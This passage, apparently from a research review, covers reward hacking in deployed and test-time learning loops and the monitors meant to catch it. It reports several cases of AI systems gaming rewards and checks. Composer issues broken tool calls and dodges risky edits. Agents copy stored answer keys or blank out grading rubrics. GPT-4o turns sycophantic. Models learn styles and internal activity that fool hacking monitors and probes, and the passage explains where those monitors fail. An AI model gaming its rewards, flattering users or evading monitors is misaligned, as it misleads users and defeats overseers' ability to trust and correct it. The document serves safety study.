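Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 cases and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies a model's existing tendencies, making safe models safer and unsafe ones less safe. The one increase fits this account, but the result for the smallest Qwen model doesn't, because that model complied with 74% of the tuned prompts at first and with none afterward.

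Their explanation based on how votes were counted fits better. The loop took the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 responses comply but all end differently, and 17 end with the same apology, the apology gets the most votes. TTRL therefore seems to amplify the most uniform response, which may not be the most common behaviour. These models became safer largely because of how their responses happened to end, and operators shouldn't count on that.

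Accuracy in mathematics also fell as safety improved. The table shows percent accuracy on AMC, with the range across the three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | After TTRL on mathematics only | After TTRL with harmful requests mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 |
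| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0–9.0 |

All 15 runs did worse than TTRL trained on mathematics alone, even though Khattar and colleagues trained them for longer so that each model saw as many mathematics problems. In eight runs, all with Llama models, accuracy ended lower than it started. In the training logs, models reused the same stock phrases for different problems. A model that answers everything with boilerplate also complies with fewer harmful requests, so some of the apparent safety may come from lost ability.

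When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with 50 ordinary instructions, compliance with harmful requests still rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. They suggest that the loop rewarded following instructions in general. The rise may be the more worrying result for an operator, because it can happen without an attacker. In most cases, TTRL on mathematics alone barely changed compliance with harmful requests.

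A simple defence is to give no reward unless the answer that wins the vote is a number. In the test with the smallest Qwen model, this prevented both the change in safety and the drop in mathematics performance. The defence failed when each input combined a harmful request with a mathematics question, because the response then contained a number to vote on. Training on such combined inputs raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with a different set of harmful requests from 1% to 45% and cut its mathematics accuracy to 3.3%. But every input in that run was an attack, and combined inputs built from other harmful requests had only a temporary effect on the same model. It is not known how small a share of the inputs an attacker would need to control to cause such damage.

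### More judges, stronger judges, retrained judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine independent judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 2% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Two independent judges who settle ties by a coin toss are still wrong 20% of the time, so most of the expected benefit disappears. One method that accounts for the overlap between judges beat simple majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the empty responses, but a method in another study recovered at most 11% of what independence would have provided. Neither method has been tried as the reward in training.

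Asking one judge several times does not reliably reduce its errors. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Using stronger judges has worked best, within limits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But larger judges aren't always stronger. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and made few false acceptances, while the largest ones accepted more empty responses. A stronger judge also can't supply criteria that the rubric leaves out, and a reasoning judge can be persuaded to change its verdict.

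Retraining a judge on known tricks works well against those tricks. Zhao and colleagues cut off 20,000 model answers after the first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of empty responses and matched GPT-4o's agreement with people. A judge trained from the same base model without the extra examples accepted 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from training the model as a judge at all. They did not test whether a model in training could find new tricks against the improved judge.

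Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review did run that test. Retraining the judge cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A fresh search then found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked the pattern that a model had exploited. In both runs with the block, the model exploited a different pattern, 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

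Occasional use of a trusted check gives less protection than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiment with the favoured word, consulting a perfect checker at every tenth step only delayed the harm from milder flaws. Preventing collapse required a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word. For the council, that would mean checking half of all updates against the meter database, so the judge would save it little work.

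## Reports from deployed systems

Few deployed systems have a perfect check available at every other update, so their operators rely largely on user reactions. Most public information about these feedback loops comes from the companies that run them.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, that reads files, runs commands and edits the user's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on users' behaviour.

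Cursor records how users respond to the current version of its Composer model. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, uses them to update the model's weights, and releases the new version if its test suites show no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, so someone may work with several versions of Composer in one day. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the rewards come from the same version that the update will change. Jackson and colleagues warn that with rewards from an older version, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

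The regression check includes CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the requests are short and often vague. These tasks are closer to real work than most tests, but they all come from one company, so they could miss a flaw that shows up only in other people's projects.

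Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product at the same time. The table shows the reported changes for Composer 1.5 and undesirable ways each measure could improve.

| Measure | Change | How it could improve without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% | The model avoids difficult edits, or users miss the errors |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Users give up without complaining |
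| Waiting time | −10.3% | The model does less |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. They don't publish the reward formula either, but part of it depends on the model's edits, so the first measure may be close to what the model was trained to increase.

A model can raise the share of its edits that users keep by avoiding risky edits, without writing better code. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests call for routine edits, of which users keep 90%, and the other 20 call for risky edits, of which users keep half. Users then keep 82% of all edits. If the model stops attempting the risky ones, they keep 90%. Cursor's account doesn't show that this explains the A/B results, but Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

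### Two ways around the reward

The first hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an invalid call avoided the penalty that an attempt at a hard task usually received. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds 10% of the time, an attempt scores −0.8 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Composer started to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

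Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce the same pattern without any intention to cheat. Penalties make ordinary attempts less likely, and behavior that escapes the penalties replaces them.

In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which asking another one became worse than attempting the edit. The share of responses containing edits would therefore have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

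Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the first hack, how long either one lasted, or how many users were affected.

### Whether live users make hacking harder to hide

Jackson and colleagues think that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will object when they don't get it, which in effect alerts developers to each attempted hack.

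A programmer who asked for a working function would not accept the empty answers that fooled the language-model judges described earlier. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) offers some evidence that real user feedback can work better than a learned reward model. In live tests of a video recommendation system, rewards from user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for rewards from the learned model. However, watch time itself measures user behaviour, so the comparison favours the reward that uses such behaviour directly.

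Cursor's own record is weaker support than it first appears, because watching what the model does seems to have mattered at least as much as having real users. Monitoring caught the second hack, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any complaints about it. Cursor has also caught hacks in simulated training, where there were no users to object. While training Composer 2, its researchers saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using every tool except the terminal. A later Cursor post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Automated monitoring agents helped find that problem.

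The claim also depends on a condition that reward hacking puts in doubt. Jackson and colleagues write that increasing the reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

Users can object only to failures they recognise. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit counts as a success even if it adds a security hole that nobody finds for six months, or a test that passes without checking anything.

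People may even prefer some failures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations in which Claude's replies could distort users' beliefs or take over their judgements and decisions, for example by confirming a suspicion about a partner or scripting a breakup message. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts in ways they often regretted. One would expect this pattern if people penalise the harms they notice and reward some that they don't.

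The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody rated alternative replies, so the study can't show that users liked the distortion itself. It also found that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was more neutral than the raw ratings. Using that model to choose among up to 32 replies did not much change the share of distorting replies.

Code completion has a milder version of the problem. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant to maximize the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept and save little work. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

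### A controlled test with heart reactions

One company, Meta, has published a live experiment that measured a reward hack against a control group. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

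| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn of a conversation that the user was trying to continue.

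Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. About 20,800 more of those million replies contained the word "bye". The loop's reward came from the few users who left hearts. Many users found the goodbyes odd, but most of them gave the loop no signal.

This counts against the idea that live users expose a hack. The measured user response improved while the hack spread, and the researchers identified the problem by reading replies. They also classed the middle version as free of visible hacking, although its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so the 16% drop is only an estimate of what users lost. The experiment covers a single round of training on past reactions, whereas a live loop would also have trained on the new heart reactions.

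### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user ratings in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seemed to worsen the problem in some cases. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

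OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

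A rating given moments after a reply is also weak evidence of the reply's later effects. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This was easier to deal with than a continuous loop would have been, because it was a single release that OpenAI had trained beforehand. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. An operator running a loop on Cursor's schedule could have released about ten more versions between Friday and Sunday, each trained on reactions to the one before, and would have had to work out which earlier version was safe to restore.

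Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that personality and behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

### A habit that spread across releases

Drift can also be slow and trivial enough that nobody investigates it for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The company looked into it in November 2025 because users had complained about an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher happened to notice the creatures.

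The cause was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The habit also grew in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, and developers reused some of the models' outputs as training examples for later models. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit.

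This happened through ordinary training over several releases, not in a live loop. In a live loop, a small preference in one reward could likewise spread beyond the setting where it applied, and reused outputs could carry it forward. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but an assistant's growing preference for exact-looking figures would be much harder to measure, since many of the figures would be correct.

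### Agents that rewrote their own instructions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running optimization loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. These loops changed only prompts, whereas the failures described above came from changes to a model's weights. In each loop, one language model rewrote an agent's instructions, the agent worked through a set of test cases, and the loop kept whichever instructions scored best. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure in the scoring.

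In the clearest report, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, one agent scored 100% with the files and 68.1% without them. On five other test sets, perfect scores fell to between 35.3% and 88.9% once the answers were out of reach. Wahi discovered the copying by accident. One case had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal legal violation, so no agent could have scored 100% without copying.

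Other changes earned better scores without improving anything. One was the rewrite mentioned earlier, which opened every explanation with a block of terms that the judge scored highly. In another loop, which tuned a judge of code quality, the optimizer replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the human scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the empty prompt. A person caught the problem during an audit.

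Because of a data-processing bug, a trusted answer key marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent lost points when it correctly reported the missing clauses, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge. After tuning on 15 repositories, the judge gave exactly the same score as human engineers on 12 of them (80%), but it matched the reference scores on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). That implies 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). Overfitting doesn't explain the whole drop, because engineers had scored only the original 15, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 23 repositories to 28, compared with 25 under the original prompt.

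### The case for checks that can't be persuaded

Wahi concludes that a language-model judge should only advise the loop, and that the final decision should rest on deterministic checks. These are fixed rules that give the same result however persuasive the text is. In his system, software rejects any change that adds too many examples, makes too many edits, contains instructions to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. A language model reviews the remaining changes but can't overrule a rejection. The system then reruns the test cases, which takes nearly all of the computation, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

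Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. Six involved changes that passed the rules and were approved by the reviewer, but then made the agent worse. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the best evidence for his position, because they show that even a careful reading of a change doesn't reveal how it will perform. The total of 13 is less reliable because it includes the empty rubric, which by his own account the loop accepted until a person intervened.

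Wahi's rule for undoing harmful changes is deterministic, but it compares pass rates, and in the free-form contract tests a language-model judge decides which answers pass. A block of terms the judge favours would raise the pass rate, so the rule would keep it. Wahi relies partly on held-out test cases to reveal this kind of overfitting, but they wouldn't help if the same judge scored them. His checks should work well against copied answers, broken formats and sudden drops in performance, but they offer much less protection against a judge that consistently prefers the wrong thing, such as exact-looking figures.

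The evidence comes from one family of models, single runs and test sets of 9 to 100 cases. It is still more detailed than most companies provide, and Wahi reports several failures of his own safeguards.

### What companies' own accounts can establish

An account like Cursor's is good evidence that a failure can happen. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing bug, and outsiders can check whether its explanation makes sense. Cursor's does, because discarding invalid examples would encourage broken tool calls.

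Cursor's report is poor evidence of how often failures happen. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 in a year. Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks as examples, both with fixes, but don't say how many versions Cursor released or how many hacks it found. Companies can also report only the hacks they notice, and they choose which of those to publish.

The A/B tests at Cursor and OpenAI had control groups, but they measured whether users responded better, not whether hacking increased. To learn what live training adds, a company would have to train the same model with and without it and count the same unwanted behaviours in both versions. Han and colleagues came closest, comparing three versions and counting goodbyes. Without such counts, comparing companies is misleading, because the company that reports the most hacks may be the one that looks for them hardest.

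### The argument for learning in use

None of this shows that a model with fixed weights would be safer. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a deployed system that can't be optimal and still receives a reward signal should never stop learning. They reason that the world is too complicated to learn in any finite training period and keeps changing. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommendation alters what someone likes. Outside conditions and the operator's goals also change, and unforeseen situations arise. A fixed system gets worse until people notice and retrain it.

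In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns from each completed match between driver and rider. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new methods, with the old one serving as a control, and reported more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue, millions of additional rides and shorter waits.

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. After an update, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Assuming the same number of opportunities, the total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%. Users benefited from fewer unwanted interruptions but didn't receive much more useful code. The figures also don't show whether continual learning did better than monthly retraining on the same data would have.

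Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed system is safer because developers can test it exhaustively. They argue that the tests go out of date as the world changes, and that fixed systems then degrade or need human intervention, both of which carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version for when the learning system misbehaves. This is a fair answer to the assumption that leaving a model alone keeps it safe, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer continual learning to careful periodic retraining, which would also respond to change and would leave time for tests.

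Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted". Ride completion at Lyft fits that condition, because a completed ride is close to what Lyft and its passengers want and a failed one is obvious within minutes. But Behdin and colleagues also list click-through rates and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, and experience at Meta and GitHub suggests that such signals become unreliable once a system is trained to raise them. For the council's assistant, the argument would support learning from meter readings that arrive later, but not from the council's first impression of the report.

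The learner they ultimately want would also decide when and how to update without human intervention. Cursor's loop still depends on its engineers, who wrote the reward and had to correct it at least twice after the model found a way around it.

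## Tests of monitors for systems that keep adapting

A judge's score rises both when a system's work improves and when the system exploits a flaw in the judge, so a monitor needs a second source of information to distinguish the two. Cursor, for example, caught one of its model's reward hacks by tracking how often the model edited code, not by tracking the reward. Monitors differ mainly in which second source they use.

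| Second source | What the monitor does with it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Measures the error rate on a sample of live cases | Small or rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| The system's own uncertainty | Counts unsure answers as likely errors | Errors that the system makes confidently |
| Altered copies of an output | Tests whether the judge's score depends on layout | Flaws that survive reformatting, such as invented figures |
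| Records from an earlier version | Measures how far the new version has moved | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Another judge, or the model's internal activity | Looks for signs of hacking | Hacks that fall in the monitor's own blind spots |

### An alarm based on true labels

Some live work does eventually get an answer key. A technician might check some of the assistant's loss figures against the pipes, for example, weeks after the reports went out. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn such labels into an alarm:

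1. Before release, the operator measures the error rate on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound on the true rate. In their simulations, 1,000 cases put the bound about 2.5 points above the measured rate, so a measured 10% would give 12.5%.
2. The operator decides how much extra error to tolerate. A tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm line at 17.5%.
3. As labels arrive in use, the monitor updates the average error rate since release and calculates a lower bound on it.
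4. The monitor raises the alarm when the lower bound passes 17.5%.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however the requests change. The method assumes that cases are independent, but an agent's requests may not be, because users react to what the agent did last time.

The lower bound has to hold at every moment, which an ordinary statistical bound does not. An ordinary 95% bound is wrong 5% of the time if it is checked once, at a planned point. An operator who recalculates it after every case and acts on the first alarm has many more chances to be misled by an unlucky streak. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data in which nothing changed and allowed a 10% error rate. An ordinary bound stayed within that rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li,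 2026) tested what it describes as standard industry practice, an ordinary test repeated on a rolling window after every observation. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Bounds that hold at every moment, called *confidence sequences*, avoid this problem but are wider at any one moment, so alarms about real changes come later.

Averaging errors over all cases since release delays the alarm further. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 cases with 10% errors, and then an update raises its error rate to 30%. It takes another 600 cases before even the true average reaches 17.5%, and longer before the lower bound does. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test does. This gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average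 time to a false alarm could be as short as 20 cases, so each test has to be much stricter.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that supplements a few true labels with many from a second model. The monitor uses the true labels to measure how wrong the second model tends to be and corrects for that bias. The researchers tested it on a small question-answering model, with one true label and 15 model-made labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step 450.

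That is a modest saving, but the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the labelling model is poor. A worse model only reduces the saving, so an operator could use a judge in this role without trusting it. The saving would probably shrink if the loop were also optimizing against that judge, because the judge's scores would track the true error less and less closely.

### When the judge itself changes

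Many companies use a judge that another company runs and can update without notice. If scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge stricter. To tell these apart, Li sets aside a fixed set of outputs with human scores, called *anchors*, and has the current judge re-score one anchor at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

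In tests with two real changes to a judge, this method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs with a new model version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. Li found that one average over all topics never detected a mild decline confined to a single topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items, but a separate tally for each topic did. The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and a less sensitive version cost 21%.

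However, anchors would not reveal reward hacking. If the council's assistant learns to get higher scores from an unchanged judge by inventing figures, the judge's scores for the old anchors stay the same and its scores for new reports go up. Li's monitor checks for falling scores and for a changed judge, so it would detect no problem. Only human scores for the assistant's current reports would show that the judge's scores are too high.

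### Uncertainty in place of labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the labelled alarm to models whose weights change in use, by averaging the error of each version on the cases it handled. The paper then describes a monitor that needs no labels on live cases. It flags an answer when the model gives its top choice a low probability, and uses the share of flagged answers to estimate a minimum error rate.

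Suppose that before release the monitor flags 12% of all answers, made up of 7% that are wrong and 5% that are right. In use, it flags 30%. If flagged right answers still make up only about 5% of all answers, at least about 25% of live answers must be wrong. The monitor raises the alarm when a lower bound on this estimate passes the limit.

The calculation assumes that the share of live answers that are flagged but right is no larger than that share was before release plus the share of live answers that are wrong but not flagged. Unflagged errors therefore make the assumption easier to meet. Suppose the model becomes confidently wrong, so that 40% of its live answers are wrong but the monitor flags only 10% of all live answers. The assumption easily holds, and the monitor correctly calculates that at least 5% of answers are wrong, but it raises no alarm. This doesn't violate the monitor's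 guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues reduce this risk by resetting the flagging threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled cases from before release. They tested the monitor on image classifiers with four methods of adapting the weights. On heavily distorted images, it raised the alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on undistorted images, or on satellite images where the error rate had risen but was still within the limit. The assumption almost always held, though checking it requires labels. Cutting the labelled set to 100 cases delayed the alarm little or not at all.

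They also deliberately made one model collapse by adapting it with a very high learning rate until it gave every image the same label. The monitor caught this soon afterward, probably because a collapsed model also gets nearly all the cases in the labelled set wrong, which makes the reset threshold flag nearly everything.

So the monitor can cope with a model that grows confidently wrong, provided the errors also show up on the labelled cases. It can miss errors that occur only on live questions. In the earlier test where a model ended up wrong on all 32 of its training questions, a labelled set drawn from elsewhere would have shown an improvement. The flip rate can't reveal such errors either.

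Uncertainty also worked poorly as a warning signal for methods that adapt only a classifier's last layer. The alarm failed under severe distortion until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with a measure of how far an image lay from a typical member of its class. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, the label-free monitor never raised an alarm, while monitors with labels raised one 160 to 200 steps after the error passed the limit. The model's weights were fixed, so the test didn't include the threshold resets that the method relies on. Even when label-free methods raise an alarm successfully, they can't measure how far performance has fallen (*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

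### Stress-testing the judge's score

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test for hacking that alters an output and scores it again. For text, the test makes five copies with a different layout and the same content, and five with the same layout and reworded or condensed content. It then calculates what share of the total drop in score comes from the change of layout.

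Suppose the judge gives a water report 9 out of 10. Removing the headings and bullet points lowers the score to an average of 6, a drop of 3 points. Rewording the content lowers the original score by only 1 point. Layout accounts for 0.75 of the combined drop, above the test's threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the report.

| Setting | Human-labelled cases | Flags that were right (precision) | Hacks caught (recall) |
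|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in games and simulations | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

The language-model figures slightly overstate typical performance because they match the result for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The averages across all eight are about 72% and 76%. Elsewhere, Akter and colleagues report 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which combines the stress test with two other detectors.

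Precision also depends on how common hacking is. About 17% of the language-model cases were hacks, and the system wrongly flagged about 6% of honest outputs. If only 1% of outputs in deployment were hacks, roughly one flag in nine would be right. Such flags could still help in choosing which outputs a person should read, but not in blocking outputs automatically.

The stress test is designed to detect when the judge rewards layout. On its own, it caught only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because these remain after reformatting, as would invented figures in a water report. Another detector, which tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of the same cases. Akter and colleagues say the system needs no further human labels after setup, but it's hard to see how a live system could track agreement with people without collecting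 new ratings. In the experiments, people rated outputs at all ten checkpoints.

The system typically warned of a decline in quality three checkpoints before people noticed it. In one case, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over training, and the warning came at the fourth checkpoint. The judges in these tests all stayed fixed during training, so the tests don't show how the system would handle a vote, which changes along with the model.

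### Comparing a new version with old records

Before anyone uses a new version, an operator may want to know whether it is hacking. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the new version's score from records of the old one. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new version would take more often than the old one did, and less weight to the others. If the two versions behave very differently, a few records carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

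*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a forum post from August 2026, tests whether that breakdown could itself serve as an alarm for hacking. In the experiment, a model with half a billion parameters played Wordle with 156 possible words. The proxy reward overvalued letters in the wrong position, while the true reward was for solving the game quickly. The table shows how much of the old version's record remained usable for each new version (less than 5% triggers the alarm) and how often the new version chose words that the old one almost never chose.

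| New version | Usable share of 2,000 games | Choices the old version almost never made | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 64% | 5% | No |
| Trained on the flawed score, but not hacking | 48% | 2% | No |
| Worse player | 12% | 12% | No |
| Much better player | 3% | 1% | Yes |
| Three hacking versions | 0% | 15–16% | Yes |

The alarm caught every hacking version, including one that solved more games than the original model but took so long that its true reward fell. It also went off for the version that played much better and missed the one that played worse, so it measures how far behaviour has moved rather than whether it has improved. To check whether any of six statistics tracked hacking rather than distance, the author then compared a hacking version with a harmless one that had moved about as far. None of the six passed the test, which was fixed in advance.

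Unfamiliar word choices did separate the harmless versions from the others. But the study didn't include a hacking version that stuck to familiar words or a good version that preferred unusual ones, and either could break the pattern. The hacking versions were also artificial. Seven attempts to produce one by training on the flawed score failed, so the model was trained to imitate a scripted cheat instead.

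The method would be harder to use on longer outputs. If a new version makes every word of a 500-word report just 1% more likely, the whole report becomes about 145 times as likely, so a few reports could easily dominate the estimate. For an assistant that writes reports, many ordinary updates would probably set off this alarm.

### When the monitor's verdict feeds the reward

If an operator penalises whatever a monitor that detects hacking flags, the monitor becomes part of the judge. *hacktrace* (2026) points out that training on a monitor's verdict changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

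Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In the main task, the model wrote programs and could cheat by overwriting the tests. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the program. Another was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When either monitor was used to apply a simple penalty for cheating, most of the ten training runs still ended with the model cheating.

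The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict this. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by reversing some of the true verdicts at random. Those that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors that started out at least as accurate. This fits the earlier finding that consistent errors in a judge do more damage than random ones.

A hack received a reward of 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With a 10% chance of being missed, a hack averaged 0.8, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.25. If the model finds a style of hack that the monitor misses 30% of the time, the average for a hack rises to 1.4, which again exceeds the average for an honest attempt.

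The model found styles that made the language-model monitor more likely to accept a hack. Among hacked programs, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with this monitor, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Against the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed, then shifted its internal activity so that the probe gave the same kind of text a lower score.

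Keeping a monitor out of training didn't fully protect it. In three runs, the accuracy of the language-model monitor used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The tricks evidently worked on judges in general, as they did in the reasoning-judge experiment described earlier.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also encouraged evasion. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers, because its main reward came from escaping the monitor. Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to evade the probe, but the model could still use hacks that the probe had always missed.

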